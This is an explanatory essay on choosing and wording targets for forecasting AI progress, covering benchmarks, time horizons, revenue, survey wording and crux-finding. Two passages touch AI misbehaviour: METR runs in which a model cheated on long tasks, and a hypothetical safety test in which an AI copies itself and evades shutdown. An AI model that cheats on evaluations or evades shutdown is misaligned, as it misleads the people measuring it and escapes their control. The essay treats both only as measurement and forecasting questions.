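METR (2026) describes benchmarks as standardised and easy to repeat, but warns that their results often overstate what AI can do in practice. Companies also work to raise their scores, and Epoch AI reports that this is some people's job for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Such benchmarks may also have a ceiling below 100%. The models Epoch has tested have together solved only 87% of the SWE-bench problems, and Epoch cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. An organiser should tell forecasters about any known limit,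 because some people in a 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

Adding new problems to a benchmark can delay saturation, but it makes scores harder to compare. LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, changes its problem set over time. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted a top score on the benchmark's hardest problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025, but the institute warned that scores on later sets might be lower.

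People can disagree about when AGI will arrive and still expect the same benchmark scores. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it will take decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress reveals about how close human-level AI is. If they expect the same scores, no benchmark will show which of them is right. Their forecasts are more likely to differ on targets that measure how useful AI is outside benchmarks.

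Time horizons are easier to interpret than most benchmark scores, but forecasters disagree about how long a horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon this would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. By the next update, the project preferred estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, partly because an automated coder might not correspond to any finite time horizon.

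Long horizons are also hard to measure. In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure it accurately. An organiser also has to choose the date carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's three groups of panelists nearly agreed about the end of 2026 but were up to nine years apart on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, a target that may take years to resolve.

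Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers pay for AI only if they expect it to help them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extended to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. However, OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through cloud providers, while Anthropic counts everything the customer pays. Revenue would also keep growing for a while if the models stopped improving, because more firms would start to use them.

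Forecasters can disagree widely about revenue. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for at most 4 times, both below Epoch's projections from past trends. Only seven people answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), but the middle half of their combined forecast for the end of 2025 ran from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. An outdated starting figure can distort such forecasts. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gave forecasters a total of $4.7 billion for 2024, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August. Epoch estimates that the true year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have answered about $14 billion using the first figure and about $19 billion using the second.

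Hours of work assisted by AI relate more closely to the economic argument because they measure adoption. But the measure could fall as AI improves. If an AI agent takes over a task that took someone ten hours with AI help, and that person now spends only an hour checking the result, assisted hours drop from ten to one. Sempere sees a similar difficulty in measuring automation, because new technology often changes the product, as when portable music players gave people a new way to listen to music without automating concert halls.

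Research speed-up matters most to people who disagree about whether AI will accelerate its own development. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

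All of these answers may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of those contacted by email replied.

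These differences have a large effect on forecasts. In a simple model from the AI Futures Project, the coding speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. It would take 28 months if the current speed-up is 1.4, METR's lowest figure for value, and 16 months if it is 3, METR's figure for speed, a difference of about a year. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers.

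Economic statistics measure what many people ultimately care about, but they take a long time to show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose two economists expect average growth of 2.5% and 3.5% a year over the next five years, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The divergence between their forecasts is 0.35 nats per five-year period, so it would take about nine independent periods, or 45 years, to get 20-to-1 evidence for one forecast over the other. GDP also leaves out much of the benefit of free or cheap services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay.

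### The 2026 question set

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project run a yearly survey that combines several of these kinds of target. The 2025 edition had five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's ratings of dangerous capabilities, one about revenue and one about public concern. OpenAI dropped one of its risk categories that year, so the organisers could not resolve the question about it. For 2026, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion.

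The new set relies more on measures that do not saturate when a single test does. One question, reproduced in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* on the prediction-market site Manifold, asks for a rate of progress. The organisers fit a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of all models that set a record in the preceding twelve months. This reduces the effect of one lucky measurement, but the answer still depends on the starting values. A Manifold trader noted that METR had revised its late-2025 values upward, which would make progress in 2026 look slower.

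The general capability question, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, uses Epoch's combined index. At one point, traders gave no five-point range more than a 29% chance, so the target easily meets Dafoe's requirement of near-term uncertainty. But a market price combines traders' views, so it can't show how much they disagree.

To see how well such a set separates people, imagine one forecaster who expects fast progress and another who expects slower progress:

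| Outcome for 2026 | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster | Nats if the fast forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles in under 4 months | 65% | 30% | 0.26 |
| ECI reaches 170 | 70% | 40% | 0.18 |
| Leading companies' annualised revenue reaches $110 billion | 60% | 35% | 0.13 |
| Net public opinion of AI is below −10 points | 55% | 50% | 0.005 |

The total is 0.58 nats, or evidence of about 1.8 to 1. Even if the targets were independent, the organiser would need more than five years of similar results to reach 20 to 1. The targets are probably not independent, since the first two both measure AI capability.

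Revenue may depend on capability too. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Cotra expected the index to rise by 15 points in 2026, from 154 to 169, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow only 3.6-fold, from $30.5 billion to $110 billion. The revenue target is most informative once the ECI result is known, because it can then be used to test whether a given rise in capability still increases revenue as much as before.

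Public opinion is less closely tied to capability, but it is a poor guide to AI progress, and poll results depend on the wording of the question. In the latest result from the YouGov poll used for Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, people who thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits led by 11 points. In a poll by David Shor that Cotra cites, optimists led by 4.4 points. Cotra would have preferred to track public concern by AI's median rank among political issues, but she knew of no regular poll that measured it. The AI Futures Project also wonders whether it should have chosen a better measure of public concern for its earlier predictions.

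The choice of panel limits what these questions can reveal. The AI Digest recruited the 421 people in the 2025 survey mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. To test fast views against slow ones, an organiser would need to recruit more people with slower views, like Erdil, or the largest disagreements won't appear in the forecasts.

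For the most extreme outcomes, even a varied panel is not enough. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. By her definition, this means the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to test this by dismissing its staff. It would also take 21 independent targets with the same forecasts to give evidence of 20 to 1 in her favour over a sceptic who says 1%.

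Sempere adds that questions about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity resolve too late to be useful. Forecasters also have a reason to predict that AI won't bring unimaginable wealth, because if it does, a prize for having predicted it will be worth little. A high estimate of some risk may lead people to prevent it, which makes the forecast look wrong. Some people who expect a catastrophe have no strong views about the years before it, so near-term targets cannot test their position.

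He also suspects that AI may take a course that forecasters are not considering, just as most observers failed to predict the rise of large language models. An organiser who selects targets only by comparing existing views may miss such a surprise. A few broad measures, such as revenue, are therefore worth including because they could reflect an important change even if nobody had predicted the technology behind it.

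## Wording a target so that everyone answers the same question

A well-chosen target is useful only if all the forecasters read it the same way. Otherwise, differences in interpretation may make people who agree about AI appear to disagree, or hide a real disagreement. An organiser can't detect either problem from the numbers alone, and recruiting more forecasters won't fix it.

### What a clairvoyant would ask

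Tetlock's clairvoyance test can reveal ambiguous wording before the survey opens. If a clairvoyant would have to ask what a word means, the forecasters will have to guess, and they may guess differently.

A clairvoyant asked "How many white-collar jobs will AI have eliminated by 2031?" would need to know which jobs count as white-collar, and how to tell whether AI or a recession eliminated them. FRI avoided the question of cause by asking only how much the number of jobs would change. Murphy and colleagues define white-collar work as six US occupations: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. Anyone who reads the list knows what the target means. But software developers hold 37% of these jobs, so if a fifth of the developer jobs disappeared and nothing else changed, the total would fall by 7.3%. A forecaster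 who skipped the list and pictured all office workers would expect a much smaller fall.

Even complete knowledge of what happened doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. FRI counts a drug as AI-discovered if its development made significant use of AI in processes that probably would not have occurred without AI capabilities from after 2022. Someone who knew the drug's full history would still have to guess whether chemists would have found it anyway. An organiser could instead ask whether the developer named an AI system as the source of the compound in its published account. This measures AI's contribution more crudely, but people are more likely to agree on the answer.

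Some targets pass the test but are still hard to resolve. A clairvoyant could count every driverless taxi ride in the US, but no official source publishes the share of ride-hailing trips that are driverless. FRI estimated a baseline of 0.27% for the end of 2024 by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by a daily total of about 13.6 million. Waymo reported its figure in April 2025 and was growing very fast, so the baseline is probably too high for 2024. If the companies' reports don't settle the question in 2028 and 2031, outside experts will have to make a similar estimate.

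A question that fails the test can still be useful for tracking opinions. FRI told panelists that it would never resolve the technological Richter scale question, because the answer is inherently subjective.

### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can matter. The group surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, about 740 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It asked in one question when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and in another when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

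| Survey | Median year for every task | Median year for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is about seven decades later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. If an organiser had given the task wording to computer scientists and the occupation wording to economists, the two professions would have seemed to disagree by about seventy years. The gap is about five times the 13 years by which the median date for every task moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

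Nobody knows exactly what causes it. The occupation question came after a list of specific occupations, which may have reminded people of difficult cases. Some respondents may also have thought that a job involves more than its tasks, or imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about whether the machines could be built. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many of the researchers had never thought about the question in these terms and formed an opinion on the spot. Small changes in wording can greatly affect such opinions.

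AI Impacts now recommends combining the answers to both questions, whereas earlier summaries focused on the question about tasks. Combining them avoids relying only on the wording that produces earlier dates, but the result depends on how much weight each wording gets, and it doesn't show which wording is closer to what researchers believe.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey fixes a probability and asks for the year, or fixes a year and asks for the probability. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of passing an image-recognition milestone said 2020. When the survey instead asked for the probability by 2026, the answer was also 50%. Someone who expects a 50% chance by 2020 should normally give a higher probability by 2026. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in forecasts of conscious machines.

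An organiser can test whether a question's form changes the answers by giving one form to a random half of the panel and the other form to the rest. If the halves' answers differ by six years, a three-year difference between experts and superforecasters who answered different forms is weak evidence of disagreement. The organiser can also show each forecaster what their answer implies in the other form and let them revise it.

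How a question is asked can enormously change estimates of very small probabilities. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. When people answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The second version also gave the probabilities of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and these examples may have had more effect than the format. Near-term targets with probabilities between 10% and 90% are probably less vulnerable, but the result is a good reason not to compare extinction estimates from surveys that used different formats.

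### When the starting figure is wrong

Forecasters need to know what AI can already do, and researchers often don't. An AI system called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019. AI Impacts still asked in its 2022 survey when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, because it wanted to repeat its 2016 questions exactly. Alexander reports that the median answer was 2027, though three judges agreed that Pluribus had already reached the milestone. Some respondents may have assumed that AI Impacts wouldn't ask about something that had already happened, and so taken the question to mean something harder.

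LEAP reduces this problem by showing panelists a baseline, but a wrong baseline can create a new problem. When FRI asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, it gave a current figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version estimated a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the baseline panelists saw, but only 4.4 times the new baseline of 4.1%. It implies that the share will double about every two years from the old baseline, or about every three years from the new one. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth would have forecast 37% from the new baseline, while one who directly estimated how much of a working day AI could assist might still have said 18%. The survey can't show how many people reasoned in each way, so panelists may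 not have had in mind the growth rate implied by the report's comparison of 18% with 4.1%.

It would be better to ask the panel again with the corrected baseline. If there is no time, the organiser should at least report the figure that forecasters saw. The range is also a problem, because its upper end is four times its lower end. If a source publishes a range, the target should specify whether the midpoint or some other value counts.

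Even simple figures need checking. FRI's background table for blue-collar jobs gave the 2024 total as 4.53 million, which was the white-collar total, instead of about 4.18 million. The text beside the table correctly stated growth of 2.67% over the year, but a panelist who calculated growth from the table's totals would have got 11.3%.

### Rival meanings of AGI

People often compare dates for AGI without checking whether they refer to the same thing. LEAP's definition and the two that Metaculus uses differ in several ways:

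| Definition | What the system must do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier | Pass the SAT, a US university entrance exam; interpret ambiguous sentences; play video games | Pass for a human in conversation and explain its choices |
| Metaculus, harder | Answer expert questions on any subject; pass programming interviews; assemble a Lego set | Pass for a human in conversation and explain its choices |
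| LEAP | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and convince most of the panel |

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the easier version in August 2028 and the harder one in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the easier question and about 1,900 had answered the harder one on the same website, so most of that four-year gap probably comes from the different definitions. The median LEAP expert's date, 2050, is about 18 years later than the Metaculus date for the harder version. That gap also reflects different forecasters, and the LEAP date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

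To see the effect of definitions alone, imagine one forecaster who expects the following:

- In 2029, AI passes the easier Metaculus tests.
- In 2032, AI outperforms strong professionals at all non-physical work, but costs 16 times as much as they do. The cost then halves every year.
- In 2036, a system that passes the other harder Metaculus tests can also assemble the Lego set.
- In 2045, machines do every task, including all physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

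The forecaster would answer 2029 for the easier Metaculus question, 2034 for LEAP (if the panel recognised AGI at once), 2036 for the harder Metaculus question and 2045 for the AI Impacts question about tasks. These dates span 16 years, even though they all follow from the same view of the future. If LEAP required AI to cost no more than human labour, that condition alone would move her LEAP date to 2036.

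Forecasters won't necessarily expect the definitions to be met in the same order either. One who expected excellent robots but expensive knowledge work would predict that the harder Metaculus definition will be met before LEAP's. So an organiser can't convert one date into another by adding a standard number of years.

Definitions can vary even within one document. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the eighth wave gives the definition in the table, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't mention cost or a panel vote. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date should include the full definition.

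### One scenario question, three meanings

FRI's scenario question led to the best-documented dispute about wording in LEAP. FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030, and the experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, but FRI had asked for a share of votes. A share of votes is different from a probability of victory, since a politician who expects to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain of winning the election.

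Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out how much it could matter. A forecaster might give a 23% chance of rapid progress, but also think that the panel will recognise it only 90% of the time and will wrongly choose "rapid" 20% of the time when progress is slower. She should then give a 36% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice:

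0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Even without that bias, if the panel is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is 28%.

Forecasts of vote shares are different again. Suppose another forecaster trusts the panel's majority to be right but expects some dissent. She thinks 85% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15% if it isn't.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
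| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What share will choose "rapid", if FRI scores squared error? | 31% |
| What share will choose "rapid", if FRI scores absolute error? | 15% |

The 31% is the average of the two possible vote shares, weighted by their probabilities. It is the best answer under squared error, which FRI uses for single estimates, although she doesn't expect the vote to be near 31%. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, 15%.

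The calculation also works in reverse. Let s be the share she reports, a the share she expects if progress is rapid, and b the share she expects otherwise. Her probability of rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

If an expert reports 23% and expects a vote of 85% if progress is rapid and 15% if it isn't, her probability of rapid progress is 11%. If she expects 60% and 10% instead, it is 26%. FRI didn't ask experts what votes they expected in each case, so nobody can recover their probabilities from their answers.

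FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But we still don't know how panelists understood the question. As titotal points out, the question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Some panelists likely gave probabilities and others vote shares, so the average mixes the two.

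Murphy and his co-author Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel. In 2030, people may still disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress would have no agreed answer to score forecasts against. Karger added that a stubborn expert who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what his peers will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report, since each of its five main findings had other support. titotal accepted much of this, but replied that readers can't separate someone's view of AI from their view of the panel when all they have is a single number. A person who expects unmistakably rapid progress with 50% probability could give the same answer as one who thinks panelists choose at random.

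He proposed splitting the question. Forecasters would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and FRI would not score these. They would then give the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress really were rapid. FRI could score those answers in 2030. This takes longer, but an organiser with room for only one extra question could still ask for the forecaster's own probability.

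### How broad categories hide disagreement

The same question could also hide disagreement because it had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. FRI asked only for the best match, so someone who expected AI to stall completely and someone who expected it to do everything in the slow scenario could both predict a large vote for "slow". Bouchard put the chance that AI would reach even that scenario by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%, while some panelists thought AI had already reached that level.

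The panelists who thought AI had already reached the slow scenario disagreed with Bouchard about the present as well as the future. FRI tested versions of the question with a section on current abilities, but longer surveys can make people answer less carefully. A shorter check is to ask each forecaster whether the target would resolve as "yes" today.

Forecasts can look bold for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In LEAP's fifth wave, FRI asked when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its summary, FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

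Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that this misrepresents them. The baseline came from forecasts made in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where AI has an advantage. FRI also tests several systems every two weeks, so one could pass by luck. If a system slightly worse than the baseline had a 1% chance of beating it in any one test, there would be a 63% chance of at least one win in 100 independent tests. Many respondents who gave early dates therefore thought the milestone would mean little.

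Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down the milestone. But the full FRI report had made similar points, which suggest a better target. An organiser could require one system to beat the baseline on average over six months, and score questions about politics separately from those about weather and finance. Superforecasters' dates for politics would then show whether they expect AI to match human judgment there.

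### What a later panel can settle

A vote by experts is sometimes the only practical way to resolve a target, because no instrument measures "the general level of AI progress". Murphy and colleagues cite research in which pooled expert estimates later proved accurate. Such a vote can show which forecasters are good at predicting expert opinion and, if the experts judge the technology well, which ones predicted the technology itself well.

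A panel vote can't reveal a mistake that most experts share. The panelists' standards may also change. If AI writes excellent novels in 2028, panelists may find this so ordinary by December 2030 that they vote for "moderate" progress. Someone who had predicted the technology perfectly would then get a poor score. FRI tries to prevent this by comparing AI with human professionals and the publishing industry's standards as they were in 2025.

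The membership of the panel can change as well. FRI told respondents that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy specialists, and promised to recruit a similar group if it changed significantly. However, of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. This difference may not affect the result much, because the professions gave similar forecasts. But if most of the sceptics left over five years, the panel could vote quite differently, even with the same balance of professions.

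The voters will also include people who made forecasts and would benefit if the vote matched their forecasts. One person has little influence over a large panel, but many people could lean the same way. FRI plans to reward votes by comparing each person's answer with those of their peers. Such methods can encourage honest answers, but they can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. An organiser could also use separate judges who have made no forecasts on the target.

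The AGI target also depends on a majority, so a small change in opinion can change the result. It resolves as "yes" if 51% of panelists agree that AGI exists, but not if 49% do. Forecasting the share who agree avoids this problem. An organiser who needs a yes-or-no target can publish the exact vote alongside the resolution.

### Cheating, test conditions and corrections

Published measurements can also be ambiguous. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. The lowest figure is less than half of the 24 hours that Ajeya Cotra expected for the end of 2026, and the other two are far above her forecast.

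Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 50%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. So depending on the rule, the task is beyond, at or within the model's 50% horizon. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecast of how much useful work AI can do, though it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly.

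The software around a model can matter as much. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A target of 90% would resolve as "no" with the first and "yes" with the second. If one forecaster had given that target an 80% chance and another 20%, the choice of software would decide which got a Brier score of 0.04 and which got 0.64.

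The foundation treats the standard result as the fair comparison between models. An organiser who wants to know what customers can do with a developer's best tools might prefer the other result. Either choice is reasonable if forecasters know it in advance.

A rule written in advance can still fail when something unexpected happens. FRI's FrontierMath target uses the original problems if Epoch AI changes them, so that a change in difficulty doesn't affect the result. But in June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so following the rule would mean testing AI on problems with known errors. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score only 58% on the original set, below the median expert forecast of 75% for 2030. Some errors may have been less serious, so the real effect could be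 smaller.

A better rule would separate corrections from changes in difficulty. It could allow corrected answers and the removal of broken problems, but exclude new problems. It would also state exactly what happens if a model has trained on the test. Murphy and colleagues write that FRI "may" adjust or disqualify such a score, so even a clairvoyant who knew the model had trained on the test would have to ask what FRI would do.

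Cancelling a target when its measurement fails can favour one side. Benchmarks often stop being useful because AI has become too good for them. If the organiser cancels the target whenever this happens, forecasters who expected fast progress lose credit for some of their best predictions. It is fairer to name outside judges in advance and tell them which question to decide.

### A poor question rewritten

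A clairvoyant could not answer the question "Will AI soon be able to do a week of programming by itself?" without first asking what "soon" means, how reliable the AI must be, what kind of programming counts and whether the system must be available to the public. She would also need to know whether "a week" means the time the AI takes or the time a person would take.

METR's time horizon can settle most of this. To rise from the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours in May 2026 to 40 hours by the end of 2027, the 80% horizon would have to double about every five months. That is between the four-month and seven-month trends that forecasters often cite, so people who expect different trends should give clearly different probabilities. The rewritten target includes unreleased models, so a result like the one for Mythos would count. It is narrower than the original question, since METR's tasks are tidier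 than most programming jobs, but everyone can forecast the same thing:

> What is the probability that at least one AI model will have an 80% time horizon of 40 hours or more, according to METR results published by December 31, 2027? The horizon is the time a skilled person would need for METR's software tasks, however long the model takes. Unreleased models count if METR has tested them and published a result. Runs in which METR finds that the model cheated count as failures. If METR has changed its tasks, the model's result on the newest version it was tested on counts. The answer depends on METR's central estimate, but if METR gives only a lower bound, a bound of 40 hours or more resolves the target as "yes". Revisions count until December 31, 2027. If METR publishes no result for 2027 that fits these rules, or gives only a lower bound below 40 hours, three outside evaluators will decide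 by majority vote whether the best model METR tested, or could have tested, by the deadline would more likely than not have reached 40 hours under these rules. The organiser will name the evaluators before the survey opens, and none of them may submit a forecast.

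## Finding the questions that would change minds

Two people can interpret a target the same way, disagree sharply about how it will turn out, and still learn nothing from the result about the argument they care about. If both think benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI is dangerous, next year's score won't change either person's view of the danger. They need a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. To find one, an organiser has to ask people what they expect and what they would conclude from each possible result.

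FRI's 2022 tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart on the risk of extinction from AI, and critics suspected that the two groups hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments. In the spring of 2023, FRI brought together people who disagreed about that risk to search for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

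### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. It found many of them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so they weren't a random sample of worried experts.

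The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Together with FRI's staff, participants produced about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting targets, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 targets and about an hour on each of four others.

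For every target, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if the event happened. FRI worked out the risk without the event from these answers. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 20%, gives an event a 40% chance and would then raise the risk to 26% must put the risk without the event at 16%:

(0.20 − 0.4 × 0.26) / 0.6 = 0.16

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, but the two groups' views hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments or the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a development outside the project.

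Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics themselves argued nearly the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

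### How much one person expects to learn

To compare possible cruxes, FRI needed a measure that takes account of both how likely an event is and how much it would change someone's mind. Let r be a person's present probability of a catastrophe and c their probability that the event will happen. Let r₁ be the probability of a catastrophe they would hold if it happens, and r₀ the one they would hold if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate

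value of information = c × D(r₁‖r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀‖r),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of how well a target separates two forecasters. Here it compares a person's later view with their present one. The result is the improvement in log score on the larger question that the person expects from learning how the target resolves.

The value is highest for a target that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. That answer would be worth

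−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r),

which is a measure of the person's present uncertainty. Dividing the value of information by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty that the target is expected to remove.

Maria and Jack are invented forecasters. Maria is concerned about AI and Jack is sceptical. The target is whether a safety test will show, by 2030, that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown.

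| | Maria | Jack | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test finds this | 40% | 5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.88 points |
| Risk if the test finds it | 26% | 1% | 25 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 16% | about 0.07% | 15.93 points |

With natural logarithms, Maria's value of information is

0.4 × 0.0105 + 0.6 × 0.0053 = 0.0074 nats,

or 1.5% of her uncertainty. Jack's is only 0.0007 nats, but he has much less uncertainty to begin with, so the target would remove 7.8% of it. A ranking in nats would make the target look ten times more useful to Maria, while a ranking in percentages would make it look five times more useful to Jack.

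People as confident as Jack can't expect to change their minds much. His current probability must equal the average of the probabilities he might hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Since he is now at 0.12%, he can give at most a 0.6% chance (0.12/20) to ever reaching Maria's 20%. During a call, one of the real sceptics guessed that they had a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low, and raised it tenfold.

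### Each side expects the other to move

A target can teach both people something and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI therefore uses another measure, the value of discrimination, for pairs of people. If their risk estimates are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a‖b) + D(b‖a).

The value of discrimination is how much they can expect this to fall:

disagreement now − [w × disagreement if the event happens + (1 − w) × disagreement if it doesn't]

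The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. To get it, FRI converts both probabilities into odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. For Maria's 40% and Jack's 5%, w is 15.8%. A negative value of discrimination means the pair should expect to disagree more after the target resolves.

The compromise hides an important difference between Maria and Jack, which is easier to see in percentage points. On Maria's probabilities, the expected gap after the test is

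0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15.93 = 19.56 points,

so it shrinks by about 0.3 points. On Jack's, it is

0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 15.93 = 16.38 points,

so it shrinks by 3.5.

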